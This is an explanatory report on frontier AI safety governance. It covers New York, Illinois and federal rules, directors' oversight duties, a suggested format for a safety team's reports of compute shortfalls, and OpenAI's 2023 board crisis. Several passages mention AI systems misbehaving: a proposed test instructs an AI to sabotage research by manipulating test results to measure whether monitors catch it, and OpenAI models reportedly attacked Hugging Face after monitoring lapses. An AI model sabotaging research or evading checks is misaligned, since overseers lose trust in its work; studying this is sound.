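New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds little for a team with a shortfall. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions and requires no independent audits. New York's general whistleblower law still covers employees, and LawAI considers it broader than California's because it also covers contractors and reports of serious danger where no law has been broken.

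New York has an advantage because a regulator can add to the rules. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department's cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers, which it amended in 2023, already requires the board or an equivalent body to confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources to cybersecurity. The new office could consider a similar rule for AI developers, although it would have to show that the act permits one.

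In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2027, large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the person who reported and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. California's statute already requires all of these, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois law as going further. The bigger change comes in January 2028, when large developers must begin paying for an annual independent audit of their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move towards independent verification, since earlier laws relied mostly on self-reporting by developers.

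If the framework promises a set number of attempts, an Illinois auditor could find the cyber team's shortfall by comparing the framework with the test logs. Every framework must also cover internal governance, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026). If a company promises in that part of its framework that a named executive will review resources every quarter, the auditor can check that too.

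The auditor is unlikely to judge whether the company spends enough on safety in general, because the audit concerns compliance. But the act requires companies to publish audit results, so directors would have trouble claiming they never heard of a shortfall the auditor described. Employees can't count on the auditor to describe it, since an auditor may check only a sample of the company's promises and leave out the cyber test.

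### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the clearest American promise to bring safety teams' reports to a board, has no legal force. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

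The accord has four layers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the first as internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity. The second is an internal team that checks that these controls work and that problems are fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent board committee that must "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee must also receive reports from the auditors.

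The cyber team could argue that its reports should reach the committee because it operates one of these controls. The committee has also promised to ensure the company fixes any issue they identify. But the accord doesn't mention resources or give the team the right to write its own report or meet the directors without an executive present. An executive could combine ten teams' reports into one page and still comply with its wording.

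The internal team and the auditor check whether controls operate as intended, so the result also depends heavily on what the company "intended". A test of 100 attempts fails this check if the approved plan was 500, but passes if management changed the plan to 100 the week before. Auditors should therefore ask for earlier versions of the plan and the reasons for any changes.

According to CNA (2026), the companies and the administration set dates on 3 December. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim", a weaker promise, to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. A safety team with a shortfall could use these dates, since a new committee has to decide what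 reports it wants and could ask for a list of reduced or cancelled tests at its first meeting.

Under the US AI accord, each company chooses its own auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the accord. But a large developer that falsely claims to have kept its promise under the accord could break SB 53, which forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks.

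### Why a written warning matters to directors

Directors have a legal reason to want news of a shortfall even where no AI law requires it. Anthropic, OpenAI's for-profit company and Alphabet are Delaware corporations, and Delaware courts can hold directors personally liable for failing to oversee a company. Shareholders bring these lawsuits on the company's behalf, and lawyers call them *Caremark* claims after a 1996 case. The court in that case held that directors must try in good faith to have a system that keeps them informed.

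In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors fail in this duty if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. Shareholders must show bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products were linked to three deaths. Managers had received warnings about unsafe conditions in its factories, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety, and no procedure that required management to pass the warnings on. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead, reasoning that the directors had to make some effort to monitor food safety because it was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Shareholders of a company that makes little besides AI models could make a similar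 argument about model safety.

The Boeing case is closer to the situation of a safety team that has been refused resources. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to sue the directors. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't discuss safety regularly, and had no way to receive employees' safety complaints. Management usually decided what the board heard. After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The directors later settled, so no court decided whether they were liable. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

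Directors who have received no warning can defend themselves by showing that they had a reasonable reporting system and that it didn't alert them to the problem. They lose that defence once the minutes record that the cyber team made 100 of 500 attempts. If they then do nothing, they risk being accused of knowingly ignoring a danger. They can still decide against the team. If they question management, consider a delay and record sensible reasons for going ahead, the courts will normally respect that decision even if it turns out badly.

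A written warning is also easier for shareholders to find. They can ask to inspect company records before they sue, but a 2025 change to Delaware law largely limits them to formal documents such as minutes and material the board received. Those documents include a page in the board papers but usually not an email to the head of research.

In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers must also report serious warning signs in their area to someone above them. A head of safety who is an officer could cite this duty to justify going to the board. The executive who refused the chips may have the same duty, but probably won't see the refusal as a warning sign.

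These claims very rarely succeed. The judge in *Caremark* called the idea "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. A case about the software company SolarWinds shows why. Hackers used its software to break into its customers' systems, including those of US government agencies. Shareholders complained that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack came to light. The Court of Chancery still dismissed the case in 2022, because directors had delegated the subject to committees and poor reporting didn't amount to bad faith. The judge also gave weight to the shareholders' failure to show that the company had broken any law.

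SB 53 could make a similar case about AI somewhat stronger. It requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so directors who ignore a report of an unfinished test may be ignoring a breach of the law. Courts treat that much more severely than a bad business risk. A team that reports a shortfall should therefore name the framework commitment it affects. Even then, shareholders would probably sue only after a disaster, and any money they won would go to the company.

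### Can public bodies use the reports?

A regulator that receives a report of a shortfall needs people who can understand it. When the EU code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the total staff implementing the AI Act to 200. In their experience, the office's staff were excellent but too few, and always working to urgent deadlines. They also recommended a channel for whistleblowers, and Ganz and Koch report that the office has since opened one. A safety team could tell the office that the team's own test was too small, but the response may depend on how many other cases the office is handling that week.

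In California, the attorney general can take a company to court if it has broken its framework. If research is merely slow, LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports and risk summaries, lacks clear powers to make them change their behaviour. Ganz and Koch are more hopeful, and believe the office could specify in detail what companies must report. The statute requires the office to set up a way for companies to submit summaries but doesn't expressly allow it to dictate their contents, so such a requirement might face a legal challenge.

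Ganz and Koch wrote that California's government had barely any AI expertise and that the attorney general's office was hiring one expert. They also cited a survey by Koch's organisation of employees at leading AI developers, in which no respondent felt confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They didn't give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of employees' reports, which may show how many people use the channel.

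Illinois has put its emergency management agency in charge of its law, in consultation with the attorney general. Staff who specialize in emergencies such as floods may know very little about whether 100 attempts are enough. The yearly audit may therefore matter most in Illinois, because the auditor must meet competence requirements and can do some of the technical work before officials see the result.

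The federal government has a centre for AI safety, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, within the Commerce Department. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The White House also negotiated the accord with the companies, so an official who learned that one of them had cut short a safety test might hesitate to embarrass both the company and the White House.

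## What should a report of a shortfall contain?

Directors and officials usually have to decide how to respond to a shortfall without having run a test themselves. "We need more compute" doesn't help them, because it leaves out what the compute is for, how much is missing and what will happen without it. There seems to be no published standard for how an AI safety team should report a shortfall, though auditors and hospitals have rules for parts of such a report. The rest of the format described here, including the order of the parts, the triggers for early reports and the layout of the log, is a suggestion, and the company in the example is invented.

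### From a promise to a gap

An AI developer plans three releases between April and June. In its safety framework, it promises to put every model through six suites of tests before release, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The safety team's report should open with that promise, quoted exactly, with the framework's date. If the promise is vague, the team should say so and cite the approved test plan instead, because management can easily rebut an exaggerated promise.

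The next item in the report is the work the promise requires. Three releases with six suites each make eighteen suites. Each suite takes 5,000 processor-hours (a processor-hour is one chip running for one hour), so the team needs 90,000 processor-hours. It has 54,000, which is 36,000 too few, or 40 percent less than it needs.

Directors may suspect that the team has padded its estimate, so the report should explain how the team arrived at 5,000 hours. If earlier suites took between 4,600 and 5,300 hours, the report can give that range and add that 54,000 hours would be enough only if each suite took 3,000, well below what any earlier suite took.

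The report then sets out what the team asked for and what it got. On 2 March it requested 90,000 hours, and on 16 March the executive in charge of the chips granted 54,000. It should also record the type of chip and the dates the hours are available, because hours available only after the release are useless for this purpose.

The report should also state what the missing hours would cost. At $3 each, the total would be $108,000, a small sum for a large developer. But if every chip is already in use, the hours would have to come from either customers or capability research. The team should ask management which would lose them, because that choice matters in Gan's model.

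### What the company will not know

The team can complete ten suites with 54,000 hours, leaving 4,000, which is too few for an eleventh. The report has to identify the eight of the eighteen suites that will be incomplete, because ten suites can be spread over three releases in very different ways. The team could test the first model fully, run four suites on the second and leave the third almost untested. Or it could run the three most important suites on every model and have enough hours left for one more.

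Auditors have to explain this kind of choice as well as report a shortage of resources. The rule, reproduced in the Port of Los Angeles's audit plan for the 2026 financial year, calls for them to explain why they left out an audit. According to PwC's *A chance to reframe Internal Audit*, auditors must name any high-risk area their plan does not cover and tell the board when important people in the company make conflicting demands on their time. An AI developer's board would learn a lot from the same information, for instance that the head of products wanted the first model tested fully while the security team wanted cyber tests on all three.

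The team should describe the resulting risk without claiming to know more than it does. It can say that the company would release the third model without knowing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that an earlier model came close to the company's limit on the same test. The team hasn't tested the third model, so it can't say that the model is dangerous.

Directors can make this part of the report easier to write by deciding in advance which risks they won't accept. Banks do this with a risk appetite statement, in which the board sets out how much risk of each kind the bank may take. An AI developer's board could adopt a similar rule that no model goes on sale before its biological-weapons tests are complete. The team would then only have to show that a release would break the rule, without having to estimate the probability of a disaster during a dispute over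 chips.

### Funding, delay or narrower tests

A board can choose more easily if it sees what each option would leave undone.

| Option | Suites due this quarter | Suites completed | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change nothing | 18 | 10 | Eight incomplete suites |
| Supply 36,000 more hours | 18 | 18 | Customers or other research lose those hours |
| Postpone one release | 12 | 10 | Two incomplete suites, and 30,000 hours of testing move to the next quarter |
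| Postpone one release and supply 6,000 more hours | 12 | 12 | 30,000 hours of testing move to the next quarter |
| Give every suite 3,000 hours | 18 | 0 | All eighteen results are weaker |

Delay and funding work best together here, although people tend to present them as alternatives. Postponing one release reduces the need to 60,000 hours, which is still more than the team has. Funding a sixth of the original gap then covers the rest.

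Postponement also adds to the team's later workload. If the company plans three more releases in the next quarter and again grants 54,000 hours, the team will need 120,000. With only 54,000, it can fully test fewer than two releases a quarter. The directors would need to know this before agreeing to a delay, because they might otherwise face the same decision every quarter with a larger backlog.

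Whether narrower tests are a good idea depends on how a suite uses its hours. Suppose a full suite makes 500 independent attempts to find the same rare ability as the earlier cyber test, and misses it about 8 percent of the time. If the attempts use all the hours, a suite shortened to 3,000 hours can make 300 attempts and will miss the ability about 22 percent of the time. If all eighteen suites had such an ability to find, the shortened suites would detect about fourteen, while ten full suites, with the leftover hours spent on an eleventh, would detect about ten.

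But testers may need half of a suite's hours for preparation, such as finding the instructions that bring out a model's best performance. A suite shortened to 3,000 hours then has time for only 100 attempts, as few as the cyber team managed, and will usually miss the ability. The shortened suites would detect about seven of the eighteen, so running fewer suites in full would be better. A director can't work this out from the total number of hours, so the team should state how much of each suite is preparation and which plan it would prefer if it gets nothing more.

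When resources run short, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) allows auditors to use an alternative to a requirement, but expects it to achieve the same purpose. The head of audit must document the reasons for it. By that standard, a shorter test is acceptable if the safety team can explain why it still answers the same question as the full test. If the team can't, the company is accepting a risk, and someone with the authority to accept that risk should sign for it.

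Scottish hospitals have rules for a similar decision. The *Health and Care (Staffing) (Scotland) Act 2019* requires procedures for staffing levels that endanger patients, and a manager may sometimes decide against a clinician's advice. Under Scottish Government guidance, the arrangements must then cover the risks the decision causes and ways to reduce them. The clinician must receive the decision with the reasons for it, and there must be a way to record that the clinician disagrees. UNISON Scotland, a trade union, notes that this right to record a disagreement doesn't apply to a final decision by the health board.

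A risk acceptance for the shortened tests could follow the same pattern. It would name the executive who made the decision, list the suites and each one's chance of missing a dangerous ability, and give the reasons. It would also describe any precautions, such as releasing the model to a few hundred customers first, and include the testers' objection in their own words. It could also set an expiry date, perhaps thirty days after release, by which the team must have run the remaining attempts, because temporarily shortened tests can easily become the norm.

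### Management's answer and the decision

Management's response belongs in the same document, in management's words. It may narrow the question the directors face. Suppose the executives reply that the second release is only a small update of the first, so four of its six suites would repeat earlier work. If they are right, the team needs 70,000 hours and the gap shrinks to 16,000. The directors then have to find out whether the two models are similar enough to share test results, rather than decide whether safety deserves more compute in general. An outside expert could probably assess the similarity within days.

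The report should end by asking for a decision by a specific date. The team might ask the board to instruct management, by 10 April, to supply 36,000 hours, to postpone one release and supply 6,000, or to sign a risk acceptance for the suites it intends to cut. In each case, the executives still decide which chips to move. The deadline should be the last date on which an answer could still change what the team does.

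All of this should fit on a single page, with the calculations attached, so that nobody needs to summarise it.

### Measures for the standing report

A report on one shortfall can't show whether shortfalls are becoming more common. To see that, directors need a few figures reported in the same form every quarter. Each figure can mislead, sometimes because people change their behaviour once they know someone is tracking it.

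The number of requests made and refused shows how much the team wanted and how often management said no. The count should include the hours requested, since a refusal of 36,000 hours and a refusal of 200 otherwise look the same. But a fall from twelve refusals to two may mean that management became more generous or that the team stopped asking, and a team that expects refusals may ask for twice what it needs.

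Waiting times for compute reveal shortages that a count of refusals misses, because a request that management approves after the release has failed as much as one it rejects. Averages hide the longest waits. If nine requests take one day each and the tenth takes 41, the average is only five days. The average also excludes requests that are still waiting, so the report should list the oldest of them separately.

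The number of tests cut short is probably the most useful figure for a board, because it directly measures missing information. The report should also say why each of these tests was stopped, since testers sometimes have a good reason to stop early. For example, the model may have already succeeded, so further attempts would add little. The report should compare each test with the plan the team first proposed, because comparing it with a smaller approved plan would hide the cut.

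Vacancies show whether the company has filled the jobs it agreed to pay for. Management can reduce vacancies by hiring people or by abolishing jobs, but only hiring helps. A fully staffed team may also be weak if its experienced members have just left. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) therefore has prosecutors ask about turnover in control functions and about changes in the staff's experience and qualifications. A safety team could report both alongside its vacancies.

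Overdue safeguards are protective measures that the company planned to have in place by now. A count of them gives a missing log-in check the same weight as a missing defence against model theft, so the count needs a short description of each. Target dates can also change. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the target for the first phase of a research project on its public roadmap from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had shifted the resources to another security goal with greater benefits. That is a reasonable way to record a delay, but a report that showed only the new date would have listed the project as on schedule all summer.

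### Safety's share of compute

The share of compute a company devotes to safety is an attractive measure because outsiders can use it to compare companies. Gan mentions the AI Futures Project's proposal to set a minimum share for transparent safety research. In September 2026 Anthropic suggested that developers publish how they divide their compute, and it released its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

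Over one week in July, about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. The share was about 12 percent for research carried out by AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of this safety work. The figures depend heavily on how a company classifies its projects. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. If such work took up another 10 percent of the compute, a rival that counted it as safety could report 16 percent for the same research.

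A board that wants to know whether safety researchers are short of chips also needs a figure for their compute that excludes monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new checks at about a fifth. A company might use 6 of its 100 units of compute for safety research and then add 20 units for monitoring. If it counts both, it can say that safety's share has risen from 6 percent to almost 22 percent, although its safety researchers still have only 6 units. The monitoring may still be well worth the money.

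People also tend to drop the denominator when they repeat a share, as they did with OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. A reader would probably assume that the share was of all the company's chips, including those that serve customers, and that the work was much narrower than what Anthropic had measured.

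Safety's share of compute can fall while the amount spent on it rises. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a company's total compute quadruples in a year while safety's share drops from 6 to 3 percent, the safety teams have twice as much compute as before. Whether that is enough depends on how much more work the new models create for them. Directors should therefore see both the amount and the share for a whole quarter, because one large training run can distort the figures for a single week.

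Outsiders have tried to estimate safety's share of research from publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model sort the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share seemed to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers quickly pointed out that the count had missed many safety posts that Anthropic publishes on a separate site, and that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Finke had warned from the start that the count might have little to do with the real division of effort, and accepted that it needed a new version.

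A company could build a better classification internally. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want developers to track how compute is distributed, but note that systems to classify its use still need to be developed. They also propose recording how researchers divide their time, which would help with safety work that depends more on people than on chips. Anthropic acknowledges that such work is a limitation of its figures, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

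None of these figures measures how much risk the spending removes. If a team finds a way to run its suites in half the time, its share of compute falls and the company is no less safe. Another team might use thousands of chips on a method that fails. One experiment that Chan and colleagues propose comes closer to measuring a result. Testers instruct an AI system to sabotage research, for example by manipulating test results, and count how often the company's checks catch it. If the detection rate drops from 90 to 70 percent after management moves half the reviewers to other work, the directors have evidence for reversing the move, which a share of compute could not provide. However, a system that misbehaves on instruction may not behave like one that does so unprompted.

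### Reporting before the next meeting

Some shortfalls can't wait for the quarterly report. A company can agree in advance on events that require the team to send a one-page notice to the chair of the board's risk committee, so that nobody has to decide under pressure whether the problem is serious enough. A reasonable first list would be:

- The company has missed a published safety commitment, or the team expects it to.
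- Management has refused resources that a commitment depends on, and five working days have passed without a solution.
- Management has reduced an approved test plan within a month of the release.
- The same shortage has appeared in two standing reports in a row.

The second trigger needs a rule that silence counts as a refusal. Otherwise an executive can delay the notice indefinitely by promising to look into the request. Five days is a guess, and any fixed limit will sometimes be wrong. If a release is 60 days away and its suites take 20 days to run, the chips have to be available by day 40. If the chair needs a week to get an answer from management, the notice has to go out by day 33, even if the discussion is still going.

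Directors would learn to ignore notices if they received too many. The Scottish law reduces this danger by sending a staffing risk first to a person with lead professional responsibility in the area where it arose, who may be able to resolve it there. Only risks that can't be resolved at that level need to go further. UNISON Scotland adds that health boards must address risks that are severe or likely to occur often, which is a good reason to include the fourth trigger. A shortage of 500 hours may not matter in March, but if it recurs every quarter, the company has probably planned for too little testing.

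### A log of refusals

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's refusals comes from people's memories. A log would preserve the facts while everyone still agrees on them. For the request in the example, it would contain an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Request | 2 March: 90,000 processor-hours from the head of testing |
| Purpose | Six suites on each of three releases, as the framework promises |
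| Answer | 16 March: 54,000 hours granted by the executive in charge of chips |
| Reason given | Training of the next model has priority until June |
| Consequence | Eight of eighteen suites incomplete |
| Outcome | Open; notice to the committee chair due on 23 March |

The log should include requests that were only partly granted, because they are easy to mistake for full approvals. It should also include conversations in which a manager advises the team not to ask. The team can write down the date and what it understood the manager to say, then send the manager a copy to correct. If a later decision changes the result, someone should add a new entry without changing the old one.

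The log should also survive staff departures and reorganisations of the safety team. Internal audit or the company secretary, who keeps the board's records, could hold a copy that neither the safety team nor the executive who refused the request can edit. Prosecutors have reason to ask for the log years later. The March 2023 edition of the U.S. Department of Justice's guidance already included the question about denied requests.

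A log can also show the safety team's own mistakes, which makes it more credible. After the tests, the team should record how many hours the suites actually took. If they averaged 4,200 hours instead of 5,000, directors will see that the team asked for too much, but also that all eighteen suites would have needed 75,600 hours, 21,600 more than the team received.

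## When does going to the board amount to bypassing management?

A log of refused requests has no effect until someone shows it to the directors, but the executive who refused them may feel that this goes behind his back. Suppose the head of testing has the cyber team's log nine days before the release, along with the phone number of a director she once met at a conference. If she calls him, the board may learn the same information as it would from a formal report, but the executive could fairly resent the call. He would have little to complain about if she followed a procedure that he knew about and that gave him a chance to respond.

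### A test for authorised routes

The rules for auditors and bank risk officers suggest a test that an AI developer could adopt. A route to the board is authorised if the company has put it in writing and designated someone to receive the report. There must also be a record of the report, and management must hear about it unless the report is about management.

The written rule protects the head of testing if someone later calls her disloyal. A designated recipient, unlike a friendly director, has a duty to deal with the report. The record lets others check her claims, and telling management gives executives a chance to correct her if she is wrong.

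Bypassing management means using private influence to overturn a decision that management was entitled to make. If the company's framework promises a test with 500 attempts and only the board can change the framework, an executive who cuts the test to 100 may be making a decision that belongs to the directors. Telling the directors returns the decision to them. If the framework promises only to "evaluate" the model, the executive probably has the authority to choose a three-day evaluation. Lobbying a director over dinner to reverse that choice would then be bypassing management, even if the head of testing is right about the danger.

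### Five ways to raise the three days

The head of testing has at least five options, and company rules and the law treat them differently. Company rules mostly concern how she sends the message, while California's whistleblower laws mostly concern its subject and recipient. Under SB 53, a member of a safety team can be protected when reporting to a person with authority over her, a colleague with authority to correct the problem, the state's attorney general or a federal authority.

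A report can therefore have the company's authorisation without whistleblower protection, or the reverse. In the table, we assume that the company promised 500 attempts in its framework, so releasing the model after 100 would break SB 53.

| What she does | Company rules | California law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records the cut in a scheduled report | Authorised | Probably protects her |
| Appeals after the refusal | Authorised if a written procedure reaches the board | Protects her if the recipient has authority over her or can correct the problem |
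| Messages a sympathetic director | Usually unauthorised | Disputed |
| Complains about the executive who controls the budget | Authorised for misconduct, disputed for a mere refusal | Protects her if she uses a suitable recipient |
| Tells someone outside the company | Usually unauthorised, but the company can't forbid protected reports to the authorities | Protects reports to the attorney general or a federal authority, but generally not to journalists or outside researchers |

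The scheduled report is the clearest case of going to the board without bypassing management, because everyone knows when it is due and what it contains. People can still disagree about who may edit it. If the executive deletes the line about the 100 attempts, the head of testing has no obvious right to send the directors her own version. The rule should let management comment on the report but not remove anything from it.

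Even an authorised report can leave its author open to retaliation. If the company made no promise about the test and the report reveals no grave danger, whistleblower law won't protect her from an executive who holds back her promotion, and few testers have the job and pay protection of a bank's chief risk executive.

A safety team's right to appeal to the board is open to dispute unless the company has a procedure for such appeals. Chief executives normally have the last word on how to divide a company's resources, so a team shouldn't assume it can take the matter further. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a case where such a right might have mattered. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before those models attacked Hugging Face.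 The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The account comes from a letter by twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, who cite the New York Times. A written appeal procedure would have given the two employees a next step after the executives' reply.

A private message to a director is the hardest case, and its wording matters. An employee who writes "Our test was cut from 500 attempts to 100, so how should I report it?" is giving the director a fact and asking for a proper route, rather than asking the director to use influence, as in "Can you get him to release the chips?" The OpenAI employee who told Tasha McCauley about the missed safety review had no written route and left no record, but didn't ask her to overturn anything. That is hard to call bypassing, though a strict employer might still have objected.

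A director who receives either message should forward it to the chair of the relevant committee and tell the sender so. If he acts on it alone, the other directors can't judge the source of his information, and the executive can't respond to it. It is uncertain whether the law protects the sender, because one director acting without the rest of the board may not count as a person with authority over her. The sender is in an easier position if the director asks first, and she should then answer truthfully and keep a note of the conversation.

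An employee complaining about the executive who controls the budget doesn't have to go through him. The complaint belongs in a speak-up channel if he recorded an unfinished test as finished or threatened the employee for requesting resources, but refusing the request isn't misconduct by itself. The case is less clear if his bonus depends on releasing the model by a certain date. He may have judged the request honestly, but the employee can reasonably ask for someone without that interest to review it. Anthropic lets staff choose who receives a report of noncompliance, which helps them avoid the person they are complaining about.

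When an employee reports outside the company, the consequences depend mostly on who receives the report. The attorney general can use evidence of broken safety promises. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A journalist can publicise the three days but can't order a company to do anything about them, and the employee may lose her job for the disclosure. An outside evaluator invited by the company is an intermediate case, because the evaluator's agreement with the company determines what staff may tell them.

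### Management's case against appeals

Executives with nothing to hide can still have good reasons to dislike appeals to the board. One is that every team thinks it has too little. The head of testing knows what she could do with eleven more days, but not what the security team had to give up so that she could have the three she got. The people who train models, protect them from theft and answer customers could each write an equally sincere page about what they lack. If directors hear only from testers, they may think testing was singled out when everyone got a fifth of what they asked for.

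Management can correct that impression in its comments on the report. Two working days should be enough to write them, and the report should then go to the directors with or without the comments. If the executives know something they can't tell the team, for example that the company is about to rent more chips, they should be able to share it with only the directors.

Management can also object that directors can't compare all the claims on the company's resources. Directors meet a few times a year and see one department's case at a time. If the safety team can address them and the data-centre engineers can't, the safety team may get chips because of its access rather than the strength of its case. The objection is strong when the dispute is about open-ended research such as Superalignment's. For the directors, a yearly discussion comparing the main claims would probably be more useful than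 an appeal from one team.

The objection is weaker when the dispute is about a promised test. The directors then have to decide whether the company may release the model with four fifths of the test undone. They can do that without ranking the cyber team against the data centre, and they might reasonably allow the release after reading management's comments.

Constant appeals would also weaken the people accountable for results. An executive who must deliver a model in nine days can't plan if any team can reopen his decisions, and he will still get the blame if the model is late. Other departments would soon ask for the same right. He might start hoarding chips to settle future disputes, or avoid clear refusals because a team can't appeal a decision he keeps postponing. Directors who have divided the chips themselves also can't oversee the allocation independently.

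A company can largely settle this question by setting a threshold for appeals to the board. It might allow an appeal only if the shortfall affects a published promise or an approved test plan, removes at least a quarter of the planned work, and remains after the chief executive has had a chance to fix it. The cyber team, which lost 80 percent of its attempts, would easily qualify. The board's answer would stand unless the facts changed, and management would still choose which chips to move.

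An executive could avoid appeals by cutting every test by 24 percent, just under the threshold. The quarterly report would show this pattern if it lists cuts of every size. Management also shouldn't set the threshold alone, because it could set one that no team would ever reach.

Executives may object most to staff meeting directors without them. If the head of testing asks for a private meeting, people who hear of it will assume that something has gone wrong, so she may not ask. Making private sessions routine avoids this. The committee could see the heads of testing, security and internal audit alone for twenty minutes each after every quarterly meeting, whether or not they have anything to raise. Attendance should be mandatory, because if people could decline, attending would again suggest a problem. If the directors hear a claim they want to act on, they should put it to the executive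 concerned before deciding, unless that would endanger an investigation of his conduct.

### Senior staff go to OpenAI's directors in 2023

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the most closely examined case of senior people at an AI developer taking concerns to directors. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he got his job back and most of them left. Several participants have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's turn away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, because the suit was about Musk's claims.

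Ilya Sutskever, then both chief scientist and a director, spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports his testimony that he put it in a document at the board's request. In the 52-page document, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wrote a separate document about Greg Brockman.

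In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the document only to the independent directors because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to end the discussions, and he sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified that Sutskever reaching out was a starting point for the decision. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that she described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Altman rejected that description in his own testimony.

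Part of Murati's evidence concerned safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. A false statement of that kind could keep directors from learning about a missed review.

This did not amount to bypassing management, because a director may give evidence to fellow directors, the evidence concerned management, and the board had the authority to dismiss the chief executive. But a disappearing message is a poor way to preserve evidence, even if lawyers kept copies. Sutskever also ran a team that, by some accounts, was already short of chips, so colleagues could wonder whether he was acting as a director or as a disappointed manager. A written procedure could have sent Murati's material to a director who did not run a department.

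The board removed Altman on 17 November and said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman resigned, and Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, moved to hire Altman. At a staff meeting afterwards, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or "hostile takeover", as Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported at the time. About 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

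The directors had not persuaded the people whose support they most needed. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but she testified that she wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never received a clear explanation.

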